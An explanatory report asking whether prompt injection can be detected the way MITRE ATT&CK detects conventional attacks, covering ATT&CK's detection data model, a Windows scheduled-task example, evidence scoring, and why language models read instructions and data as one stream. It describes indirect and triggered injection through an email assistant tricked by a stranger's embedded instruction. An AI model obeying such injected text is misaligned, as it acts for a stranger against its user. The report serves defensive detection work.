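# Can prompt injection be detected the way ATT&amp;CK detects other attacks?

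## What are ATT&amp;CK and prompt injection?

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of the methods computer attackers use, based on observed attacks. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, maintains it and revises it twice a year. Security teams use ATT&CK to work out which computer records would reveal a given attack. Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. It is much less clear whether security teams can identify such records for prompt injection, since the whole attack may consist of a few ordinary sentences.

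### ATT&CK

ATT&CK began in 2013 inside a MITRE research project called FMX. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project studied how to catch intruders who had already broken into a company's network, using telemetry from the individual machines on it. Telemetry is the records that computers, networks and applications produce as they run, such as records of program starts, logins, file changes and network connections. The researchers created ATT&CK as a list of what intruders do, so that they could check whether their sensors detected it.

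The entries have different levels of detail. MITRE's *Get Started* guide defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for doing something and a technique as the way of doing it. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did in practice. MITRE's stock example is password theft, where the tactic is "credential access". One technique for this is credential dumping, which means copying the login secrets that an operating system stores, and the sub-techniques specify where the secrets come from. A procedure might be using PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to access the memory of the Windows process that handles logins.

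Every step in that procedure is an event on a machine. PowerShell starts, then one process accesses another. If the machine's owner has turned on the right logging, both events leave records, and ATT&CK's entry for a technique identifies the records worth checking.

The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services. Separate parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. The October release added techniques that involve AI.

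Defenders use the catalogue to write detection rules, compare reports about attackers in a common vocabulary, rehearse attacks on their own systems, and decide what logging to pay for. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations. That figure is four years old, and the source citing it is ATT&CK's own publisher. Still, the advisory council MITRE set up in February 2026 includes people from Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US government's cybersecurity agency, which suggests that large organisations take ATT&CK seriously.

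MITRE warns that ATT&CK covers only behaviour observed in the real world and, in some cases, published research on methods close to what attackers already do. It also warns that most techniques have several variants, so a defender who can detect one way of dumping credentials may still miss others.

### What a language model receives

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces one token at a time until its answer is complete. The context window is the whole sequence the model reads before it produces its next output.

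Someone typing into a chatbot sees only a small part of this sequence. Before each request reaches the model, the surrounding software puts together text from several places. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first. Many applications also search a collection of documents for passages that bear on the user's question and add whatever they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An assistant that handles email might receive the following:

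| Part of the context window | Who wrote it | Example in an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Keep summaries short and polite |
| Tool descriptions | The developer or an outside supplier | What the "search mail" and "send mail" functions do |
| User message | The user | A request to summarise the newest email |
| Earlier conversation | The user and the model | The last few questions and answers |
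| Retrieved documents | Anyone able to add to the collection | The company's travel policy |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the material that the tool fetched | The text of the email |

The middle column is the one that matters for security, because the developer and the user have a right to direct the assistant, while the person who sent the email, possibly a stranger, does not. Yet the model receives all of this text as one sequence. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an introduction for Taiwanese developers, explains that the system prompt, the user's input and the retrieved documents have no difference of type, in the programming sense, within that sequence. A model can often infer from the wording and layout which part is which, but no firm barrier separates instructions from the material it is supposed to work on.

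### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending email, editing files or running commands. The developer gives the model a description of each available tool. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and gives details such as an email's recipient, subject line and message. Ordinary software carries out the request, perhaps after checking permissions or asking the user. It then adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

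This loop increases the risk in two ways. Tool results bring outside text into the context window, so an agent that browses the web or opens attachments reads a lot of text written by people its user has never met. And a model that follows the wrong instructions can now take harmful actions, such as sending an email, as well as write bad text.

### Direct, indirect and triggered injection

MITRE keeps a companion catalogue to ATT&amp;CK, called ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Its entry *LLM Prompt Injection* describes malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore some of its original instructions and follow the adversary's. The entry distinguishes three kinds of prompt injection.

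In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it somewhere else, and the model takes it in during normal operation.

The email assistant can illustrate indirect prompt injection. Suppose a stranger sends the user a message about a delivery and, near the bottom, asks any software that summarises the email to finish with a recipe for lemon cake. When the user requests a summary, the software assembles the context window from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email. The injection works if the model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction and adds the recipe, rather than treating it as part of the email and either mentioning it or leaving it out. The stranger doesn't log in to anything or touch the assistant, and no malicious program runs on any machine. If the assistant were an agent with permission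 to send mail, the stranger could have asked for something harmful instead.

The third kind is triggered injection, in which a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the attack. According to MITRE's *Triggered* entry, the text may already be in that environment, hidden from the user, and the targets are often agents. In the email example, the message might sit unopened for a week until the assistant compiles its regular Monday digest. Triggered injection overlaps with indirect injection, because the text still arrives inside content that the model reads. But days may pass between the text's arrival and its effect, which makes it harder to reconstruct what happened.

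The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* makes this comparison but adds that some experts prefer to compare prompt injection to social engineering, which means manipulating people through deception, because it relies on plain language rather than code. Both comparisons are useful because prompt injection puts commands where data is expected, as SQL injection does, but defenders have to look for those commands in prose.

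### How injection differs from jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attempt, normally by the user, to get a model to say or do something that its safety policies forbid. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In 2023, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, described prompt injection as closely tied to jailbreaks. By 2025, according to SC Media, OWASP had broadened its description and separated direct from indirect injection more clearly.

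Jailbreaks and prompt injections still overlap somewhat. MITRE counts a user's attempt to extract harmful content as a possible aim of direct injection, and an attacker may use a jailbreak to get an injected instruction past a model's safeguards. But a jailbreak gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden to everyone, while an injection is defined by who gave the instruction. No safety policy forbids lemon cake recipes, and the summary above would be acceptable if the user had asked for one. Many jailbreaks contain dangerous subject matter that a filter could detect, but the lemon cake email contains none.

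### The top risk, with few recorded incidents

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications in early August. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in both earlier editions. This time OWASP also compared its practitioners' opinions with a record of incidents, and the two differed widely on prompt injection.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis of the list by the security vendor Invicti, describes how OWASP ranked the risks. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of each risk's score, and the incidents made up the other quarter. If OWASP had ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, as Coker (2026) also reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited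 Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning plausible but wrong output, was by contrast near the top in the incident record but near the bottom in the practitioners' vote.

OWASP says security teams work hard against prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the danger. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. That may be true, but the count can't establish it. The count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk, or if many injections succeeded unnoticed, because an incident enters a database only after someone recognises it. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in software products, so they probably wouldn't include one company's assistant following a stranger's email. The cause of the gap between the vote and the record is unknown, but part of the reason may be that people have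 no reliable way to detect the attack.

The possible damage is easier to establish. Excessive agency, as OWASP calls it, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list, and here the vote is broadly consistent with the incidents. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) explains the term as what an agent "has been handed": the tools it can use, the credentials it holds and the systems it can reach. Those permissions determine whether a successful injection produces an irrelevant recipe or deletes a folder. Attackers also have more ways to inject instructions. Invicti points to instructions inside images, audio and video, and to injected text that an agent saves in its long-term memory, where it can affect every later session that uses that memory.

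OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. This is sensible and limits the harm, but whoever runs the email assistant would still want to know whether a summary followed a stranger's instructions, which message carried them, and whether the same sender had written to anyone else in the company. With credential dumping, a defender can look up the technique in ATT&CK and learn which records to search. To detect prompt injection the same way, a defender would need to know which records reveal it.

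## How does ATT&CK link a technique to the records that reveal it?

For conventional attacks, ATT&CK links a technique to the records that reveal it through a chain of entries. The chain ends with the name of a log and, in the best cases, the number of an event in that log. On the ATT&CK website, the chain takes up a few lines at the bottom of a technique's page. MITRE also publishes the whole catalogue as data files that security software can load. The links are easier to follow in these files because most of them are named fields.

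The files use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for sharing descriptions of attacks and attackers. Every entry in a STIX file is an object with its own identifier, which other objects use to refer to it. MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX* describes how the objects connect. The examples in the table below come from one sub-technique, the abuse of scheduled tasks in Windows.

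| Object | Example | What it describes | What connects it to the next object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique or sub-technique | T1053.005 | What the attacker does | A separate "detects" relationship, pointing from the strategy to the technique |
| Detection strategy | DET0441 | What behaviour to look for | The field `x_mitre_analytic_refs` |
| Analytic | AN1221 | How to look for it on one platform | The field `x_mitre_log_source_references` |
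| Data component | DC0001 | One kind of recorded event | The field `x_mitre_log_sources`, which lists the logs |

### From the technique to the log

Each detection strategy belongs to one technique or sub-technique and contains very little. DET0441, for example, is little more than a title, a pointer to the sub-technique and a list with one analytic.

The detection logic is in the analytic. MITRE's *Analytic Schema* requires each analytic to cover exactly one platform, such as Windows or Linux, so a behaviour that attackers use on both needs two analytics. According to MITRE, a strategy typically has one to three analytics, though some have more. The example's parent technique covers scheduling programs on any system. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) lists five analytics for it, one each for Windows, Linux, macOS, containers (isolated packages in which companies run server software) and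 ESXi, a product for running many virtual machines on one server.

An analytic points to its records through log source references. Each reference must include the identifier of a data component, the name of a log, and a channel within that log. A data component is a kind of event, such as the creation of a process, on any system. It lists every log and channel where that event might appear, and the reference's log and channel must be on that list. In MITRE's sample diagram, one component lists event 1 from Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool for Windows, and a type of record from auditd, the Linux auditing service. A Windows analytic would use the Sysmon entry, and a Linux analytic would use the auditd entry.

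Analytics can also have "mutable elements", which are settings that each organisation adjusts for itself, such as how close together two events must be to count as connected.

The schema requires every analytic to have a description and a platform, but log source references are optional. MITRE could therefore publish a valid analytic that describes what to look for without naming any record in which to find it, so a technique may have a detection strategy even if no record is known to reveal it.

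The Enterprise part of version 20, released in October 2026, covers company networks and cloud services. By MITRE's count, it has 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components. It lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, 706 in total. When MITRE introduced detection strategies in version 18, there were 691 of them, the same as the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques. If each strategy still covers exactly one technique or sub-technique, three now have no strategy.

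ATT&CK has about two and a half analytics for every strategy, but only one data component for every 17 analytics. Many analytics therefore rely on the same few kinds of event, so a company that starts recording a common one, such as process creation, gets data that helps detect many techniques. This is a large part of why ATT&CK is useful for deciding which logs to pay for.

### How MITRE arrived at this structure

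In the first version, in January 2018, each technique had a field that listed only the names of relevant data sources. That October, MITRE added a plain-text field for detection advice but didn't mention it in the release notes.

Version 10 of ATT&CK, released in October 2021, made data sources separate objects. MITRE defined a data source as a subject that sensors or logs can collect information about, and the list eventually reached 42, including "Process", "Network Traffic" and "Scheduled Job". Each data source contained more specific data components. Those in "Scheduled Job" covered the creation of a job, changes to it, and details such as its name and timing. Each component linked directly to the techniques it could help detect, with a written note on each link.

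In October 2025, version 18 replaced those direct links with strategies and analytics. MITRE also deprecated the data source object, so the old objects remain available for reference but MITRE adds no new ones. MITRE's *STIX Schema Changelog* schedules their removal for version 4.0.0 of the data specification. MITRE kept data components and added lists of log sources to them. "Data source" is still a useful informal term for any record that helps to detect attacks.

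The change was meant to make the guidance usable by people who write detection rules. *From Text to Telemetry*, a post on Google Cloud's security forum, describes the old detection notes as something "every analyst read but no engineer could easily use". That is an outsider's judgment, from a post promoting the new system, but the old notes support it.

MITRE's *Scheduled Job* (2021) still has a set of these notes. One, on attackers who disguise a malicious task as a legitimate one, recommends monitoring a scheduled job's descriptive details, then repeats the definition of those details word for word. The note on Windows scheduled tasks is much better, but it packs advice about several versions of Windows, eight event numbers and a very long search query into one entry. An experienced analyst could work with that, but a program would have had trouble extracting the names of the logs.

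A second weakness of the old layout was that each note belonged to one data component, while good detection often depends on two or more events in sequence. The scheduled-task note belonged to the component for creating jobs, but it also included advice to check for new processes, which ATT&CK filed under a different component. An analytic can refer to several components. MITRE seems to have wanted this, since it gave many of the new strategies titles beginning "Behavior-chain detection".

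Separate fields also make errors easier to correct. In an analytic for attacks on cloud servers, ATT&CK version 18 gave one log name as "CloudTrail:GetInstanceIdentityDocument", which combined the name of Amazon's activity log with the name of one action recorded there. Version 19 changed it to "AWS:CloudTrail", according to a comparison of the two versions by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with MITRE. MITRE had to edit only one field, and any software that loads the updated catalogue gets the correction.

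But the new fields are not all filled in equally well. MITRE's *Scheduled Job Creation* (2021), last revised in October 2026, lists 20 log sources for that component. The Windows entry with the channel "EventCode=4698" gives an engineer an exact event to search for. One of the Linux entries has the channel "Scheduled execution of unknown or unusual script/binary", which describes suspicious behaviour rather than naming an event, and another entry has "None". A defender who follows the chain may therefore find a numbered event on one system and something close to the old free text on another.

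### A worked example: scheduled tasks in Windows

Windows Task Scheduler runs programs at set times or after set events, such as a user logging in. Ordinary software uses it for jobs like checking for updates. Attackers often use it to restart their own programs after a reboot.

MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), the current entry for T1053.005, lists well over a hundred hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns that have used the method. During the 2022 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, the group Sandworm Team used a scheduled task to run data-destroying software. Another group, Kimsuky, created a task called "ChromeUpdateTaskMachine" that ran a script every 30 minutes.

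An intruder can create a scheduled task by typing a command, clicking through the Task Scheduler window, or calling one of several programming interfaces. The method makes little difference to the main record. According to Microsoft's *4698(S): A scheduled task was created*, Windows generates event 4698 every time a new scheduled task is created. Windows auditing writes the event to the Security log if the computer's owner has switched on the "Audit Other Object Access Events" setting. Events 4699 to 4702 record when a task is deleted, enabled, disabled or updated.

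Suppose an intruder steals an IT administrator's password and uses it one night to create a scheduled task modelled on Kimsuky's. The case is invented, but its fields come from event 4698.

| Field | What it holds | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCreated | When Windows recorded the event | 02:14 on a Sunday |
| Computer | The machine | A PC in the accounts department |
| SubjectUserName | The account that created the task | The IT administrator's account |
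| SubjectLogonId | A number identifying the login session | The same number as in a login event at 02:09 |
| TaskName | The task's name and its folder in Task Scheduler | A name resembling a browser updater, in the top-level folder |
| TaskContent | The task's full definition | Run a script from a temporary folder every 30 minutes, under the SYSTEM account |

An analyst would probably begin with the TaskContent field. According to NXLog, which sells log-collection software, this field holds the complete definition of the task, including the command, its arguments, the triggers and the account under which it runs. Here the command doesn't fit the task's name, because a browser updater has little reason to run a script from a temporary folder. The task is more worrying still because it runs as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with almost unlimited rights. NXLog also cites Microsoft's advice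 to pay particular attention to tasks in the top-level folder.

An analyst can then use the session number to find other records. LogRhythm's *V 2.0 : EVID 4698 : Scheduled Task Created*, a guide from another log-management company, describes the number as a way to match this event with recent events that share it. In the invented case, it matches the login at 02:09, and the record of that login may show which machine the intruder connected from.

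Nobody can read every such event by hand, so the analytic describes a pattern for software to find. In AN1221, the pattern is that someone creates, changes or deletes a scheduled task, and then a program starts from svchost.exe or taskeng.exe, the Windows processes that Task Scheduler uses to launch programs. The analytic gives special weight to hidden or unusual tasks, especially those created under SYSTEM or a suspicious account. MITRE's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025) lists five data components for this analytic.

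| Data component | Log and event | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Job Creation | Windows Security log, 4698 | The new task and its definition |
| Scheduled Job Modification | Windows Security log, 4702 | A change to an existing task |
| Process Creation | Sysmon, 1 | The program that the task starts |
| File Creation | Sysmon, 11 | New files on disk, such as the script |
| Windows Registry Key Modification | Sysmon, 13 and 14 | Changes to the settings database where Windows keeps details of its tasks |

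The second row covers changes to existing tasks, which the first would miss. According to MITRE, the hacking group APT29 altered a legitimate task in the SolarWinds espionage campaign so that it ran the group's tools, then changed it back. This doesn't produce event 4698, because no new task is created, but Windows can record both changes as event 4702. The registry row helps with hidden tasks. Some attackers alter a task's registry entries so that the task disappears from the usual listings, but Sysmon can record the alteration.

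AN1221 has four mutable elements. TimeWindow sets how soon after a task's creation a program must start to count as part of the pattern. UserContext flags accounts that don't normally create tasks, TaskNamePattern flags odd task names, and CommandLineEntropyThreshold flags commands that look scrambled, as commands encoded by an attacker often do.

MITRE describes the four settings but gives no values for them, and choosing values involves trade-offs. The destructive program NotPetya created a task that restarted the computer an hour after infection, so a 30-minute window would have failed to link the task's creation to the restart. A month-long window would link them but also pair many harmless events.

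AN1221 doesn't include a search query either. The old scheduled-task note had one that defenders could paste into a log-search tool and adjust, though it was crude and mostly looked for any of several dozen file types, program names and folders in the task's definition. In this example, the 2025 redesign gave defenders a more exact list of records but less ready-made logic to apply to them.

Someone still has to write the rule, and much of the work is excluding harmless cases. The security company Elastic publishes a rule for event 4698 in *A scheduled task was created*. The rule ignores tasks created by the computer's own account and named tasks from ordinary software, such as Hewlett-Packard's warranty checker and the OneDrive updater. The event is good evidence that a task was created, but judging whether the task is malicious depends on the event's other fields and on what is normal for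 the company whose computer recorded it.

The analyst can be fairly confident that the task exists, because Windows writes the record. The intruder in the invented case chose the task's name and could make it as misleading as they liked. They had less freedom with the definition, because Task Scheduler runs the command it contains and a false command would not have done what they wanted. Windows filled in the time, account name and session number, which the intruder could not choose. It recorded the event as a side effect of creating the task.

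An intruder with enough control over a machine can still interfere with its logs. MITRE's list includes MultiLayer Wiper, a destructive program that uses a scheduled task to delete Windows event logs. But the program has to create the task before it can delete the logs, and Windows records that creation if auditing is on. A company that copies its logs to a separate server as they are written will probably still have that record after the originals are deleted.

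## What makes a record good evidence of an attack?

A record is good evidence of an attack if it exists, looks different during an attack than in ordinary use, and is hard for the attacker to avoid leaving. A record that meets all three conditions is a separable data source, and prompt injection is detectable in the way ATT&CK intends if it has one.

This is a working standard for the comparison with ATT&CK, and MITRE has not published it as a set. It borrows heavily from several years of research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense into why some detection rules work better than others. The closest published match is in *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), which criticises the coloured charts security teams use to show which ATT&CK techniques they can detect. A technique may appear green on such a chart because someone has tagged a rule with its number, even if the rule is poor.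 Feffer proposes measuring how many ways of carrying out the technique the rules can detect, how well the signal separates malicious from harmless activity, and how hard the signal is to evade.

### Does the record exist?

Some gaps in the records are easy to fix. A company that forgot to turn on auditing for event 4698, which Windows logs when a scheduled task is created, can turn it on. A company that saves only its email assistant's finished summaries has no copy of what the model read, but it could start keeping one. A gap is much harder to close when the event happens on someone else's computer.

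Attackers can also carry out one technique in several ways, and a log may capture only some of them. Feffer calls each way an implementation. An intruder might schedule a task in Windows with PowerShell, a built-in command-line program, a task definition loaded from a file, or a direct edit to the Windows Registry. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's coverage is 2/8. The Center drew its list of implementations from ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small test attacks, and used a language model to break the material down. The list can only include known methods, so a company's actual coverage may be lower than its score.

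### Does the record differ between attack and ordinary use?

Most events that an attack causes also happen for innocent reasons, so a record's value as evidence depends on how much more often it appears in attacks. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the record if there is an attack by the probability of seeing it if there is none.

Suppose a company has examined 100 malicious scheduled tasks and 100 harmless ones, with these invented results:

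| What the log shows | Malicious tasks | Harmless tasks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone created a task | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| The task runs a script from a temporary folder | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| The account had never created a task before | 50 | 10 | 5 |

The creation event has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't help an analyst tell a malicious task from a harmless one. The temporary folder does help, because its ratio is 20. The analyst multiplies that ratio by the odds, estimated before seeing the folder, that the task is malicious. Odds of 1 to 40 become 20 to 40, which is a one in three chance.

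If the account had also never created a task before, the odds rise another fivefold, to 100 to 40, or about 71%. Multiplying again assumes that the two clues are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't make the other more likely, either among harmless tasks or among malicious ones. That may well be false, because a new employee installing unusual software could produce both clues. The combined ratio would then be lower than 100.

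A missing clue is also evidence, though here it is weak. Forty of the malicious tasks and 97 of the harmless ones don't use a temporary folder, a ratio of about 0.41. Finding no temporary folder therefore cuts the odds that a task is malicious by a little more than half, which is far from enough to clear it.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense usually writes about precision rather than the likelihood ratio. Its *Definitions* page defines precision as the fraction of malicious events among all the events a rule matches, and recall as the fraction of malicious events that the rule detects. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that the rule flags. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so the same rule can have high precision at one company and low precision at another. The likelihood ratio does not, which makes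 it better for comparing records, although the rarity of attacks still affects how many alerts are false alarms.

### Can the attacker avoid leaving it?

Likelihood ratios go out of date when attackers change their behaviour. Suppose intruders learn that temporary folders attract attention, and the number of malicious tasks that use one falls from 60 in 100 to 6 in 100. Harmless software uses them as often as before, so the ratio drops from 20 to 2. A ratio calculated from last year's attacks is a good guide to next year's only if attackers can't easily change the behaviour it measures.

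Summiting the Pyramid, a project the Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2023, scores detection rules on this point. It is named after the Pyramid of Pain, security researcher David Bianco's ranking of clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The Center turned that ranking into five levels. Most of the examples below are from the Center's *Observables Quick Search*.

| Level | What the rule relies on | Example |
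|---|---|---|
| 5 | A trace common to every way of carrying out the technique | The registry key that Windows creates for a scheduled task |
| 4 | A trace common to some ways of carrying it out | A change to the directory attribute that stores a user's login keys |
| 3 | A tool that was already on the victim's system | The command line of a built-in Windows program |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brought | Commands that only that tool understands |
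| 1 | A value that is trivial to change | A file name or an internet address |

Each score also has a letter for the part of the computer that produces the record. A stands for application, U for user mode (where ordinary programs run), and K for kernel mode (where the core of the operating system runs). Records from deeper in the system are generally harder for an attacker to bypass. The Center puts event 4698 in the A column, so even the scheduled-task example relies partly on a record that a capable intruder might avoid.

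The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of a rule for detecting AdFind, a program that looks up accounts and computers in a company's directory. The rule requires a file name ending in "adfind.exe" and at least one of five terms that AdFind uses in its commands. The file name is at level 1 because anyone can rename a file. The commands are at level 2 because changing them means altering the program's source code. Both must match, so an attacker can defeat the rule by changing whichever is easier. The Center's *Combining Observables* therefore gives conditions joined by "and" the lowest of their scores, and conditions joined by "or" the highest. This puts the AdFind rule at level 1, and its full score is 1U because it uses a user-mode record.

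The Center then replaces the current file name with the original name stored inside the program. An attacker has to rebuild the program or edit its raw contents to change that name. Changing this one field in the rule raises the score to 2U, which is a real improvement but still low. The levels are only a ranking, so a rule at level 4 isn't necessarily twice as hard to evade as one at level 2. The first version of the method also assumed that defenders could trust their logs, so it left out attackers who tamper with them.

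A high level alone doesn't make a record useful. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Components of a Robust Detection* compares two ways of detecting malicious scheduled tasks. One is to search for the hash of Shamoon, a malicious program that creates them. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a match is almost never a false alarm, but changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. The other is to look for the registry key that every scheduled task creates. The attacker can't avoid creating this key, but harmless programs also create it when they schedule updates. The hash therefore has a very high likelihood ratio that may not last, while the registry key's ratio stays at about 1.

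Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, suggest a way to get some of both. The rule writer starts with traces that appear however the attacker carries out the technique, picks those most specific to malicious use, and then excludes known harmless cases. The exclusions must use details that are hard for an attacker to change, or the attacker can match them to avoid detection. A scheduled task's name would therefore be a poor choice.

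### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Some techniques leave little evidence for this procedure to use. An intruder who has just broken into a computer often looks up its network settings, which ATT&CK lists as technique T1016. Support staff do the same thing, and the records may be identical. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) gives this as an example of an ambiguous technique, one whose visible traces aren't enough to show whether the person had malicious intent.

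Their answer is to add context. Some comes from the event itself: which account acted, exactly what it did, when, and on which machine. More comes from other techniques the defender sees before, after or alongside the ambiguous one. For activity before a break-in, context comes from outside intelligence about who is attacking similar organisations.

The simplest way to combine several events is to require all of them, which Feffer and colleagues call direct correlation. It works best for a known tool or campaign in which each step depends on the one before. Loose correlation raises an alert when enough different warning signs gather around one user or machine, in no particular order. It builds a large likelihood ratio out of several small ones, so it has the same weakness as the multiplication above: the signs may share a cause. For example, an administrator investigating a fault may check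 network settings, list shared folders and query accounts within ten minutes, producing three warning signs with one innocent cause.

In the project's second phase, *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) looked for the smallest set of logs that could still detect an ambiguous technique. Each log had to help a defender tell malicious activity from harmless activity, and it had to be detailed, timely and robust enough to justify the cost of collecting it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* tells defenders to start by writing down the malicious and benign uses of a technique. This is good advice for prompt injection too, because many harmless emails contain instructions.

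The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* compares logs by awarding them up to four points for detail and up to five each for low noise, speed, context, coverage and robustness, for a maximum of 29. The Center's *C2 Over Legitimate Channels* scores logs for detecting command and control, in which an intruder sends orders to a compromised machine, when those orders travel through traffic that resembles normal web use. The best source, with a score of 26.7, was an alert from security software on the machine about one program starting another in a suspicious way.

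Despite that score, the Center concluded that "no single log source is sufficient". Records from the machine show which program made a connection, and network records show where the connection went, so a defender has to match the two. The ten best sources all scored between 25.3 and 26.7. The Center used an AI model to extend its manual scoring, so differences that small probably don't mean much.

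Because the points are added up, a log with the lowest mark for context, meaning it has no information relevant to malicious intent, would still score 25 if it had full marks for everything else. The total is useful for deciding which logs to collect first, which is its stated purpose, but it can't show that a log reveals an attack. The "and" rule from Summiting the Pyramid, under which a record is only as good as its weakest part, makes more sense for that.

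### ATT&CK's own weak cases

ATT&CK includes attacks that do badly on these tests, and a fair comparison has to account for them. Its reconnaissance tactic covers what attackers do to learn about a target before breaking in. An attacker who collects employees' names from a social network may leave records, but the social network holds them and the target company will probably never see them. This is why Feffer and colleagues turn to outside intelligence for reconnaissance. A bank can learn from such intelligence that a certain group is studying banks, but usually not that someone looked up its payroll manager last Tuesday.

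Social engineering is a closer parallel to prompt injection, because it too may consist only of persuasive words. It became technique T1684 in version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes attackers who persuade people to reset passwords, approve payments or run commands "while minimizing technical indicators". The victim has permission to do all of this, so no one breaks an access rule.

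The entry's detection strategy, DET0899, has five analytics. Each combines a communication with what the user does next, and none identifies a deceptive message from its wording alone. One looks for suspicious messages followed quickly by sensitive actions that don't fit the user's past relationships or the normal approval process. Another looks for password resets, role changes and similar approvals soon after a user has dealt with a message or the help desk, and gives particular weight to unusual requesters, new devices and odd hours. A third looks for users running commands copied from a chat, support ticket or email.

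This evidence is patchy. An email leaves a record, but a phone call to the help desk may leave none that a security team can search. A password reset is routine, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 until the analyst considers it together with the strange request that came before it. The strategy's main strength is probably that the attacker has trouble avoiding the final action, since the reset or the payment is the purpose of the attack.

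MITRE uses a similar approach for phishing through outside services such as LinkedIn. Its *Detection Strategy for Spearphishing via a Service across OS Platforms* (2025) relies on what follows the message, including unexpected new files and programs that start from a browser. Those records are fairly good evidence because this kind of phishing puts software on a machine, which pure persuasion need not do. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, normally links each attack technique to the digital objects it affects, such as files or processes, but its *Social Engineering* page lists none so far.

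Records of T1684 are often missing or hard to tell from ordinary work, even though the attacker can't easily avoid the final action. MITRE still gives the technique a number, a detection strategy and five analytics. Prompt injection could therefore be included in ATT&CK even if the evidence for it were no better than a stranger's message followed by an unusual but permitted action. A security team would need much more than that to match the evidence a Windows scheduled task leaves.

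## Do language models really read instructions and data as one stream?

Language models read instructions and data as one stream of tokens, but the stream usually contains markers that show who each part came from. Developers train models to take these markers into account, but nothing forces a model to do so, and prompt injection exploits this.

### How separate texts become one sequence

Just before the email assistant calls its model, its three input texts are still separate. The developer's instructions are in a configuration file, the user's request came through the app, and the stranger's email came from a mail server. Ordinary software handles all three and has a record of where each came from.

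The software then joins them using a template that comes with the model. The template surrounds each part with role markers, short reserved sequences that mark, for example, the start of the user's turn or the end of a tool result. A program called a tokeniser turns the joined text, including the markers, into a list of numbers, one for each token.

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. A standard model has one embedding per token. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a word such as "write" therefore gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The model also has information about each token's position, but position doesn't show who had the right to put a word there.

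Many layers of calculation follow. In each one, an operation called attention lets a position collect information from earlier positions. Pant and colleagues split what one position collects into a trusted and an untrusted part, which in slightly simplified notation looks like this:

$$\tilde{h}_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W h_j$$

Here *c* is the position that collects the information, *T* is the set of trusted positions and *U* is the set of untrusted ones. The term *h<sub>j</sub>* is what the model has computed so far at position *j*, *W* is a matrix learned in training, and *α<sub>cj</sub>* is the weight the model gives to position *j*. The model uses the same *W* in both sums and adds them together. If *c* is the point where the model is about to begin either a summary or a tool call, the stranger's email can affect which one it begins, unless all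 the weights in the second sum are zero.

The email has to influence the model, because a model that gave it no weight couldn't summarise it. The assistant should use the email's content without following its commands, but both reach it through the same weighted sum.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one.

### Why a database can keep commands and data apart

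David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the two attacks look alike. He warns that the comparison is dangerous because it could lead developers to expect the same fix to work.

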